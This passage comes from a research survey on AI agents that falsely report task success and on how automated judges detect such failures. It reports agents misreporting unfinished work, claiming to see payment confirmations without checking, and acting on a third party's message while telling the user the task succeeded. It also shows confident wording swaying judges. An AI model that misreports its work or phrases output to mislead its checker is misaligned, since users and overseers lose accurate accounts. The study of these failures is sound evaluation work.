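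| Domain | Failed episodes | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The 616 false successes are 36% of the failures but only 6% of all episodes, because the agents usually succeeded. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

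A person who read 200 of the failed episodes agreed with the patterns' classification of 91.5% of them. That sample left out the unclear episodes, which are a fifth of the failures. The larger problem is that the patterns match a single statement, while the benchmark's verdict covers the whole task. If an agent truthfully says that it refunded the kettle but forgets the toaster, the episode counts as a false success. An episode also counts as a false success if the agent truthfully says "your flight has been changed" but the benchmark wrongly required a refusal, as in Claude Opus 4.5's cabin-upgrade case. The reader saw whole conversations and should have noticed some of these cases, but did not compare the claims with the database.

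The low telecom rate may come from the simulated customer, who has a phone in that domain and can test whether it works. If the agent wrongly announces a repair, the customer may reply at once that the phone still has no signal. In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can change the records. Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, since telecom is the one domain of its kind, has just 15 false successes, and also differs in its tasks and vocabulary. The patterns may also fit telecom less well, because many of them refer to refunds, reservations and orders.

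τ²-bench also has a version of the telecom tasks without a customer, in which the agent itself declares the task done. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, found that up to 63 of 114 tasks per model ended there with no reward. In one episode, the agent declared completion with a measured speed of 27.5 Mbps, when the task required at least 200. So telecom tasks don't prevent false claims by their nature. But the models were different, which makes this weak evidence that the customer's checks are what prevents them.

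Advani's second data set avoids the wording problem because AppWorld agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Automated tests of the apps' databases establish the true outcome. The runs come from models of about 2024, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani dropped two agent designs that always wrote "success". The other two designs wrote "success" in 1,425 of their 1,879 failed runs with a stated status (76%). Another 1,042 of their runs stopped without a status. If these all count as failures without a claim, the share of failures with a false claim of success drops to 49%.

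### Current models

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran 16 newer models on 618 AppWorld tasks. They used a program to check whether each failed run's final message claimed success.

| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs that claimed success | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3% | 62% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8% | 51% | 4% |
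| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 85% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9% | 67% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 45% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52% | 98% | 51% |

On average, the 16 models falsely claimed success in 81% of their failures. The best models make fewer false claims mainly because they fail less often, which also makes their rates less certain. Claude Fable 5.1 failed only about 21 tasks and falsely claimed success in 62% of them, which is compatible with a true rate from 41% to 79%.

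Lia and Dipta then planted four everyday hazards in the same tasks, such as a message from someone other than the user asking for a change. With all four present, the share of runs that overstated what the agent had done rose from 27% to 61%. Some of these reports may accurately describe the wrong task. In about half of the runs where the agent read the other person's message, it acted on the message and told the user that the task had succeeded.

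Rates are similar in robot control. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) operated simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as building a row of dominoes or finding a fake coin with a balance. The agent has to declare completion or give up to end an episode, even if it has already reached the goal. A separate program scores the logged positions of the objects.

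Claude Code claimed completion in 94.6% of episodes, and 26.0% of those claims were false. It claimed completion in 82.1% of the episodes it failed. The corresponding figures for Codex were 91.8%, 21.8% and 70.9%. A user deciding how far to trust a claim needs the 26.0% figure, while 82.1% is the chance that the agent gives no warning of a failure. Studies of false success often report only one of these two rates, which makes their results hard to compare.

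An agent that claims success less often isn't necessarily right more often when it does. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) changes websites to make tasks harder. Four of six text-based agents ended nearly every altered run with the completion action, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 used the action in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs, respectively, had failed.

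Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a related fault. In a "surprising number" of cases, the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These cases concern the confidence of answers, so they can't be compared with the rates above.

### Progress reports before the end

Agent software often relies on the model's own statements to decide whether to continue or stop. Wang and colleagues tested these statements by requiring τ²-bench agents to end each message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. They determined the correct tag at each point by replaying the conversation in a fresh environment.

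Of the eleven models that ran all the telecom tasks, four almost never gave a tag naming their stage of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right tag at least 87% of the time before they had changed anything and after the task was done, but only 6–12% of the time in between. Most wrong tags understated progress. For the five models weakest in mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest were "completed" tags given too early.

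Three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tagged the task correctly 74–100% of the time mid-task but only 48–64% at the end, where every wrong tag described a finished task as unfinished. They may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer's problem was solved, since they made this mistake at a different rate when the task ended in a handoff to a human. GPT-6 Astra's result also depends on the parser. It wrapped its tags in a data format that the original parser rejected, which gave it a score of zero at every stage.

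The same ambiguity can produce false claims of completion. In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Although the task was just as unfinished as before, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The agent had nothing left to do, so some of these reports may have meant only that its own part was done. Wang and colleagues made both changes at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

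### Judges against a word-counting classifier

Advani gave about 300 of the τ²-bench episodes to five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The judges received the conversation and the tool results but not the database. Five sets of conditions varied the judges' task, for instance by adding a checklist, removing the agent's closing message or removing everything the agent wrote.

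The best judge at telling false successes from real ones was Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, with an AUROC of 0.64. Adding the benchmark's list of expected actions gave an AUROC of 0.63. This is surprising, because comparing that list with the agent's tool calls should reveal many of the failures.

Advani's explanation is that judges reward confident wording. Three of the judges rated episodes with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points more "completed", on a scale from 0 to 1, than episodes with admissions of failure. To test this directly, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite only the closing messages of failed episodes, turning honest admissions into confident claims. The new wording changed the verdicts of GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 on 11 of 45 episodes each, about a quarter of the total. Removing the closing message improved the scores only slightly, so the judges must have had other difficulties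 too.

A much simpler program did better. It counts words and two-word phrases in an episode and learns from labeled examples which of them go with false success. Its AUROC was 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. The program reads the closing messages that supplied the labels, so it might only be rediscovering the label patterns. To check this, Advani removed the 30 most informative phrases, and the AUROC fell by 0.001. Training on everything except the closing message gave an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. These two figures are higher than 0.83 because they come from easier tests. The results make it unlikely that the program only rediscovers the label patterns, although earlier messages can contain the same phrases.

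The mix of domains is a more serious problem. Telecom supplies 44% of the real successes and only 2% of the false ones. A program that only recognized telecom conversations and called them safe would reach an AUROC of about 0.71 on the full data, so the classifier's 0.83 is less impressive than it seems. When Advani trained it on airline episodes and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each class from the new domain raised a simpler version's AUROC to about 0.79–0.83.

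Advani also reports that if each method may flag 10% of episodes for human review, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. These numbers aren't comparable because the test sets had different shares of false successes: about 7% in the classifier's, based on the published precision and recall, and about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge could find at most 22% of the false successes in its set by flagging 10% of the episodes. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, and the classifier scored 0.83 on the judges' set as well, so it still did better, but comparing 72% with 13% overstates its advantage.

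The AppWorld comparison, in which the judges look even worse, includes only failed episodes. Advani measured whether each method could separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.54 and the classifier had 0.95, but a perfect judge would answer "not completed" every time and score about 0.5. The classifier's score shows that the sequence of an agent's actions predicts whether it will admit a failure, but not that the classifier can detect one.

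In these experiments, the five judges were poor at spotting false claims of success from a transcript. The results are weaker evidence about the strongest current models and about judges that can query the database.

### Failing to look, misreading and misreporting

An agent can falsely report "refund issued" for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. For example, reminding an agent to check the database won't help if it has already seen the error.

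| Explanation | In the refund example | Evidence needed to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not look | It never checked whether a refund record existed | A log of its actions |
| The agent misread the evidence | The tool returned an error, and the agent took it for a success | A log of what it received, and a test of whether that was clear |
| The agent misreported | Its reasoning noted the error, but its reply said "refund issued" | A record of what it had concluded |

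Neither Advani's labels nor those of Lia and Dipta can separate these explanations, because they compare only the final claim with the outcome.

The easiest error to establish from a log is an agent's failure to check the result of its action. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three unnamed models on office and customer-service tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) traces one case in which an agent falsely reported booking flights. The agent clicked "Pay", and the browser tool returned an instruction to request a new view of the page to see the result. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. The next view still showed the payment form. After another click, again without requesting a new view, the agent wrote that it could see the reservation details.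 It then added two flights, with a reservation number, to a real calendar and told the user that the booking was complete.

An agent can also rely on false evidence. In a run from the browser study, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and received a success response that the experimenters had forged. It then declared the task finished. This claim matched the response, but the agent was at fault for not checking the order status.

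*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only searches through test files and no test run. The agent had no basis for the claim, but the claim may still have been true. Matching claims to logs is also hard to automate. On 99 claims that simple rules couldn't settle, a model found support in the log for 67%, while a human coder found it for 36%. Even accurate reports mentioned only about 9% of the agent's actions on average.

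RUIBench provides the best evidence about misreading. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, in a new session, the task instructions and the last camera images the agent received before declaring completion. This judge identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and accepted at least 95% of the true ones. Codex also ran on GPT-6 Astra, so the model could usually recognize the agent's failure when asked to judge the same images.

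These figures cover 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out six whose outcome is hard to see in a still image and one that neither agent solved. In some episodes, the agent had described the problem. Codex once reported that a domino had fallen but still declared the task complete, so a user who read its message would have learned about the domino despite the false declaration. Without a fuller record of the agent's reasoning, the images can't show whether it overlooked the other failures or noticed them and declared completion anyway.

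Misreporting is clearest when the agent's reasoning contradicts its message. In another of the institutes' tests, an agent noted in its reasoning that it couldn't attach an employee handbook, then sent a welcome email saying the handbook was attached. The judge, which could read the tool calls, detected this false claim.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models misreport failures they have already been shown. In each of 100 tasks, the model sees a request and a tool call that has plainly failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program crashed, and must reply. Across six models, 22.8% of replies claimed a success that the evidence did not support. These false claims were concentrated in tasks where the user pushed for them. In the first three models tested, the rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers,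 and it was also high when the user asked the model to hide the failure. With a neutral request, it was close to zero.

This suggests that agents rarely make a false claim when the failure is visible and the request is ordinary. Many false successes in longer episodes may therefore start with an agent that didn't check the result or misread it. But the tasks in this study are short and mostly involve a single step, and an agent may lose track of an error from 30 steps earlier.

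In *Empty Commitments* (2026), four open-weight models that had no tools falsely claimed to have taken an action in 8.7% of replies. Another 37.2% of replies contained a promise the model had no means of keeping. A checker that reads only the final state can show that "I sent the reminder" is false, but it can't do the same for "I'll remind you tomorrow".

Zhu and colleagues also tested two remedies. Telling agents to be open about failures reduced false claims from 22.8% to 9.3%. Requiring every reply to fill in four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced them to 0.8%, and people rated 98.8% of those replies useful. Every task in the set had failed, however, so the experiment can't show whether the four fields would also lead agents to report failure when they had succeeded.

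## What automated judges are shown and how it changes their accuracy

Zhu and colleagues required agents to state their evidence and limitations. This gives a judge more information, but the judge still needs a way to check those statements. In Mohammadi's refund desk environment, a judge that saw only the reply couldn't detect any fault that left the reply unchanged. Other researchers have given judges action logs, screenshots and direct access to the environment state. Showing judges more usually made them more accurate, but it made some less accurate.

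### Five views of one refund

Suppose the support agent works through the shop's web pages by clicking and typing, as an employee would. It has to check that an order for a 54-dollar kettle is still eligible and then refund it. Researchers could give a judge any of these views:

| View | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply | What the agent told the customer | Whether any of it happened |
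| Action log | Which pages the agent opened and which buttons it tried to click | What the pages showed in response |
| Last screenshots | The confirmation page or an error message | A wrong order chosen 40 steps earlier |
| Screenshots selected for each requirement | The order number, the eligibility page and the amount entered | Anything that never appeared on the screen |
| Read access to the final state | Whether the refund record exists and what else is in the database | Whether the agent checked eligibility first, and any change it made and reversed |

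The reply, log and screenshots all come from the trajectory. The database is a separate source, so reading it doesn't replace the trajectory. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives three examples of desktop failures that look correct in every frame. The agent types the right formula but closes the spreadsheet without saving it, edits an image without exporting it to the required file, or adds a bookmark that the browser doesn't keep.

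Action logs often include the agent's reasoning, which can mislead a judge. In one episode from *OSReward* (2026), a collection of episodes with human labels, the agent had to run `git status`. The command never appeared in the terminal, but judges accepted the episode as successful because they gave more weight to the agent's account of its work than to the screen.

### Action logs and the final page

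*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 episodes from four models on five web benchmarks. An expert from a team of six labeled each episode for success, harmful side effects and pointless loops. A second annotator relabeled some of the episodes and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of them.

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, the share of accepted episodes that really succeeded. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and accepted 83.1% of the successes. Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, which makes it hard to compare with the false positive rates in later studies. This judge would have accepted about 15% of the failures if 30% of the episodes were successes, and 36% if half were.

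In a separate test, Lù and colleagues varied only how they showed the final page to a judge based on GPT-4o mini. The judge always received the task and the agent's actions and reasoning. It received the final page as a screenshot, as an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements), in both forms, or not at all.

| Added to the log | Precision on success | Successes accepted | Loops noticed |
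|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 73.9% | 59.1% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 46.4% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 18.5% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 16.8% |

The final page helped the judge recognize successes but barely improved its precision, and the differences in precision may be due to chance. When given a screenshot, the judge noticed far fewer loops, even though the evidence for a loop is in the action log, which the judge always had. Lù and colleagues conclude that extra information can distract a judge. The test used a single small model from 2024, so current models may not have the same problem.

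Judges made some mistakes because they lacked evidence. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and a judge without screenshots accepted the claim. In other cases, the judge had the evidence but overlooked it. An agent asked to buy a box of cereal put the right one in the cart but didn't buy it, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Showing a judge more evidence can fix the first mistake but not necessarily the second.

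### Choosing the right screenshots

An episode may produce over a hundred screenshots. A judge that receives them all must find the few that matter, while one that receives only the last few may miss an early mistake. WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's final answer and all the screenshots, or the last 30 if there are too many, but not the action log. Online-Mind2Web's judge, WebJudge, reads the action log and the screenshots most relevant to the task, but not the final answer.

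Rosset and colleagues built their judge, the Universal Verifier, to select screenshots separately for each requirement. It works in this order:

1. It writes a rubric from the user's request alone.
2. It scores every screenshot for relevance to every criterion in the rubric.
3. For each criterion, it keeps the few most relevant screenshots and extracts evidence from them.
4. It uses this evidence to settle which conditional criteria apply and to correct wrong assumptions in the rubric.
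5. It scores the rubric from the action log alone and then again with the screenshot evidence, which overrides the agent's claims.
6. It looks for side effects, decides whether the user's goal was met, and locates each failure.

For a refund episode with 80 screenshots and a rubric of five criteria, the judge would score each screenshot's relevance to each criterion, making 400 scores. The eligibility page from step 12 would be ranked only against other screenshots relevant to eligibility, so the confirmation page couldn't displace it. Scoring the rubric once with the log and once with the screenshots helps expose invented claims, because a criterion that passes only with the log suggests one. On a shopping task, the judge deducted a point because the agent had copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".

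To reduce random variation, the judge can run the scoring and the final decision several times, then take the median rubric score and the majority vote on the outcome.

Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges' verdicts with human outcome labels on their own set of 140 episodes and on the 106 episodes that outside annotators labeled. They also ran the two older judges on GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses.

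| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 episodes | False positives | False negatives | Kappa, 106 episodes | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
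| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

On the 140 episodes, the stronger model cut the WebVoyager judge's false positive rate from 45% to 10% but raised its false negative rate from 24% to 44%, so much of the change was that the judge became stricter. WebJudge also became stricter, and its kappa fell. With the same model, the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds on these episodes, so its advantage can't come from the model alone.

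The advantage is less clear on the 106 episodes, where the Universal Verifier accepted fewer failures than WebVoyager's judge on GPT-5.2 but rejected more successes. The published rates imply that only about 17 or 18 of these episodes were successes, so the false negative rates are imprecise. For example, a rate of 31% is about 5 episodes and is compatible with a true rate from 13% to 53%.

The 106 episodes are still the better test, because the researchers tuned the judge against the 140 over 32 experiments. But the outside annotators saw the judge's rubric, without scores, while they labeled. Rosset and colleagues also found that kappa on this set rose from 0.39 to 0.63 after the annotators saw the judge's reasoning. The headline 0.58 therefore depends on how the researchers collected and combined the labels.

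The Universal Verifier differs from the other judges in its rubric, its several passes and its some 2,000 lines of prompts, as well as in what it is shown. Rosset and colleagues estimate informally that better rubrics produced about half of the gain in kappa, so the choice of screenshots can't explain all of it.

### Judges that search a recording

A judge can also choose which screenshots to open. *AgentHorizon* compares this with giving a judge the whole recording at once, up to 300 screenshots with their actions. People, not agents, made the recordings, and half of the benchmark's 1,373 items have at least 121 steps. The failures are recordings that don't quite match their instructions.

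| Judge | Whole recording at once: balanced accuracy | Searching with tools: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |

These figures are for the harder part of the benchmark. Searching made GPT-5.5 better at both accepting valid recordings and rejecting mismatches. With searching, the open-weight Qwen model rejected slightly more mismatches but accepted only 75% of the valid recordings, down from 94%. Both methods gave access to the same evidence, so the difference came from how each model used it.

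The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing screenshots, because it also changed the software that ran the judge. Running the tool-using judges in a different coding program changed GPT-5.5's score by 3.7 points and Qwen's by 1.2. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared five judges that gather their own evidence with ordinary judges on benchmarks of human preferences.

A judge can detect some failures only by comparing the recording closely with the instruction. When the researchers left out the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B classified 98.9% of the recordings as successful, whether or not they matched their instructions. In one mismatched case, Claude Opus 4.7 had the instruction but accepted a recording in which a status update went to a company-wide channel that the instruction did not mention. GPT-5.5 rejected it. Across the main judges, unwanted side effects were the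 type of failure identified least often.

### Reading the final state

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what a judge gains from access to the environment. They collected 516 episodes from 155 tasks in web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they rebuilt the final state by replaying the agent's recorded actions, so a judge could query the database, list the files or look at the open document. For web research, the judge could search the internet.

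The researchers scored the judges with *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of successes accepted. Access to the environment raised F1 by about 0.13 for both models, from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper's summary reports an average F1 of 0.72 for judges with access.

An F1 of 0.72 is less impressive than it looks, because F1 ignores correctly rejected failures. If half the episodes were successes, a judge that accepted everything would score 0.67. Shi and colleagues aimed for an even split in the file and database tasks, where GPT-5 mini scored 0.68 and 0.67 with access. Without access, it scored lower than a judge that accepted everything would have, at least where the classes were balanced.

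GPT-5 mini gained most on presentations (0.45 to 0.76) and text documents (0.48 to 0.72) and least on databases (0.66 to 0.67). A likely reason is that a database session already records the results of the agent's queries, while it is hard to tell how a slide looks from a list of clicks. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

A strong model can also make up for seeing less of the state. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. More queries improved DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, but more reasoning time did not consistently improve GPT-5 mini's. Seeing more of the state didn't always help. A screenshot alone worked best for text documents, while a screenshot with an accessibility tree worked best for spreadsheets.

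Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a judge that explores the machine to learn where the application keeps its data, writes a list of requirements and chooses checks for each. The judge accepts a file read, a database query or a screenshot taken after an action as evidence that a requirement was met, but uses the agent's completion message only as a hint about where to look. It marks a requirement as met after one confirmation from stored data, and as unmet only after two separate refutations. If it can't settle the requirements, it abstains.

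The researchers ran this judge on OSWorld's desktop tasks against a judge that reads the supplied observations once. Both used Gemini 3 Flash.

| Judge | False positives | Successes accepted | Episodes decided | Accuracy on decided episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 27.9% | 75.0% | 100% | 73.4% |
| VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 78% | 88.7% |

Sun and colleagues counted every abstention as a rejection, which can lower the false positive rate but never raise it. The published rates are consistent with 160 successes and 201 failures. The single-reading judge accepted 56 of the failures (27.9%), and VeriCUA accepted 28. VeriCUA left about 79 episodes undecided, roughly 42 of them successes, and wrongly rejected only about 4 successes outright. It accepted about 17% of the failures it decided. Abstaining therefore explains only part of the drop in the false positive rate, although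 the episodes VeriCUA decided were probably easier.

A test on AndroidWorld gives clearer evidence that reading stored data helps. The researchers ran VeriCUA with screen inspection alone, then added file and database reads. With the added access, it reached a verdict on more episodes and accepted more of the successful ones, without more false positives. In the paired analysis, a read of stored data supported every additional correct decision.

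VeriCUA's advantage was smaller when it had only a recording. On WebArena recordings, it was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the best of the other judges. For 23% of the recordings, the evidence was inconclusive and VeriCUA fell back on an initial verdict from a single reading. Sun and colleagues also varied how many final screenshots a single-reading judge received. Giving it more than the usual five improved its accuracy on a hard set of episodes but made little difference on the full set.

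Some researchers give the judge the state difference instead of tools. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), agents train in simulated environments, and a judge reads the list of changed database rows to decide whether the agent made the change the task called for and no others. The researchers report less label noise from this judge than from the Universal Verifier, which they use on live websites.

### The same judge with the trajectory, the state or both

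Most of the comparisons so far changed the judge's prompts or software along with what it could see. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) kept the model and the definition of harm the same and varied what the judge could see. Its judges looked for harm instead of task success. One read the trajectory, including the agent's final message, another had read-only tools for inspecting the environment but no access to the trajectory, and a third had both.

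The researchers tested the judges on three sets of episodes. OS-Harm has 150 episodes in which an agent operates a desktop computer, sometimes for a user who wants something harmful. The other two sets come from DecodingTrust-Arena, where agents carry out attacks in a file system or a browser. The researchers changed how some attacks worked, for example by sending stolen data to a different folder, so that a judge couldn't rely on a familiar pattern.

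The trajectory judge and the state judge both gave a verdict on 127 episodes with real harm:

| Set | Both caught it | Only the state judge | Only the trajectory judge | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The trajectory judge caught 60% of the harms and the state judge 78%. Flagging an episode when either judge flagged it caught 86%. Of the 33 harms that only the state judge caught, 27 came from the two sets with the altered attacks, so that total depends heavily on the mix of episodes. On OS-Harm, the trajectory judge did slightly better than the state judge.

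The state judge caught harms that looked routine in the trajectory. In one browser episode, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The trajectory recorded only that the agent had written a card, while the stored data showed the substitution. Setia and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which an agent emails a document to the right group, but the group's membership list, which appears only in the environment, includes an outside address.

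Eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge caught came from OS-Harm episodes in which the agent went along with a harmful instruction without making a lasting change. The final state doesn't record attempts or intentions. It can also be ambiguous. After an agent erased some documents, the state judge couldn't tell deleted files from files that had never existed. A snapshot from the start of the episode, which most replicas can provide, would have shown whether the files had existed. In another episode, a keylogger had not yet taken effect when the judge checked.

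### Why one judge with both views did worse

The judge with both views had all the evidence the other two had, but it caught fewer harms than their combined verdicts. On OS-Harm it caught 69%, while the combined verdicts caught 77%. The gap was only one episode on the file system and one or two in the browser.

Setia and colleagues attribute this to how little the judge with both views investigated. On the same 150 OS-Harm episodes and with the same budget, the state judge averaged 24.1 tool calls per episode and the judge with both views averaged 12.6. For calls that gathered evidence, the averages were 18.5 and 7.4. The judge with both views could read an account of the episode and apparently relied on it instead of checking. In one browser episode, the state judge found a harm involving a payment card, but the judge with both views reported no harm.

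The drop in tool calls is large and well established, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. The combination judges each episode twice and flags it if either attempt does, so some of its advantage may come from the second attempt rather than from keeping the views apart. Giving the judge that sees both views two runs per episode and combining its verdicts in the same way would test this, but Setia and colleagues ran each judge only once per episode.

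Results from a second model also weaken the case for separate judges. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on half of OS-Harm, the published counts imply that the two separate judges combined caught 25 of 30 harms and raised 8 false alarms on 45 harmless episodes. The single judge with both views caught 24 of 31 and raised 6 false alarms on 43. The results are nearly the same, although the single judge also made far fewer tool calls than the state judge (14.9 against 25.7). Using two separate judges is a reasonable precaution, but this study doesn't prove that it is better than using one judge with both views.

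Combining the verdicts also produces more false alarms. In the main experiment, the trajectory judge flagged 6 of 86 harmless OS-Harm episodes, the state judge and the judge with both views each flagged 14, and the combination flagged 15. If one episode in twenty were harmful, about 81% of the combination's flags would be false alarms, compared with 66% of the trajectory judge's. Setia and colleagues recommend using their state judge not as a live monitor but once over a set of tasks, to find harms that the existing checkers miss, and then writing cheaper checks for those harms.

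A person could decide the episodes on which the two judges disagree. On OS-Harm, the judges agreed on 84% of the episodes, and their shared verdicts had an error rate of 15%. Combining the two judges to decide every episode gave an error rate of 20%.

The agent's wording can also influence a judge that reads the trajectory. Setia and colleagues kept the agent's command and its result identical but changed the task's instructions so that the agent described its work differently. When the instructions asked for a compliance report, the trajectory judge caught 4 of 6 harms. When they also stated that the action was authorized, it caught 1 of 6. The state judge and the judge with both views caught all six in both conditions. With only six episodes per condition, the drop could easily be chance. But it fits the trajectory judge's explanations in the DecodingTrust sets, which mentioned that the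 action was authorized, instructed or routine in 27 of its 31 misses. Advani similarly found that confident closing messages changed judges' verdicts on failed episodes.

### Labels that share the judge's evidence

A judge can have an advantage when it sees the same kind of evidence that the labels were based on. Human annotators labeled OS-Harm from the trajectories, so they could miss a harm that was visible only in the final state. If the state judge found such a harm, the experiment would count it as a false alarm. For the two DecodingTrust sets, a separate program checked the environment for harm, so the labels were based on the same kind of evidence the state judge sees. The trajectory judge did better on OS-Harm and the state judge on the DecodingTrust sets. The kinds of harm also differed between the sets, so the labels may not fully explain the results.

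VeriCUA's live results have a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues treated the verdicts of OSWorld's official checkers as the truth, although earlier audits found that those checkers make mistakes. The checkers read files and settings, as VeriCUA does, while the single-reading judge works from the supplied observations. If a checker and VeriCUA both accept a file whose contents are right but whose layout is visibly broken, their agreement counts in VeriCUA's favor. When VeriCUA's verdicts on recordings suggested errors in the reference labels, the researchers gave the disputed cases to another model without identifying the source of each verdict. It agreed with VeriCUA in 63% of them. This suggests that many of the disputed labels were wrong, but the second model may make some of the same errors as VeriCUA.

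Lù and colleagues found that official benchmark checkers accepted only 55.9% of the episodes that human experts considered successful. The checkers also scored Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on WebArena, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. If these checkers were treated as the truth, a judge would look too lenient whenever it correctly accepted a success they had missed.

*AJ-Bench* reduces the risk of wrong labels for its file, database and office tasks by having people check the labels that the official scripts produced. Some of its web research labels come from a majority vote of six models, so a judge could score well on those tasks by making the same mistakes as the models.

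Human labels depend on the annotators' standards as well as on what they can see. Lù and colleagues' annotators could open the environment when the screenshots weren't enough. Rosset and colleagues later rechecked 30 episodes that those annotators had called successful and rejected 8 under their own stricter guidelines. With so few episodes, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. A judge that rejected the same 8 episodes would be wrong according to the original labels, even though a second group of experts agreed with it.

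## How well people judge recorded agent episodes

Studies of automated judges often take human verdicts as the standard, but people miss failures too, and in everyday work they may not look very closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with seventeen developers about how they oversee software agents. Reviewing finished work was the most visible part of their oversight, and they did little monitoring while an agent was running. Researchers can imitate this kind of review by giving people a finished episode and asking whether it succeeded.

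### Errors that users of a browser agent missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 searches for tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

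In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held two. The participant read the log and believed it. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

These counts describe what the person and the agent achieved together, so they aren't error rates for an overseer. A wrong result may mean that the participant missed the error or that neither could fix it. The right answer also depended partly on the participant, because the aquarium's prices vary by day and the three people who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price.

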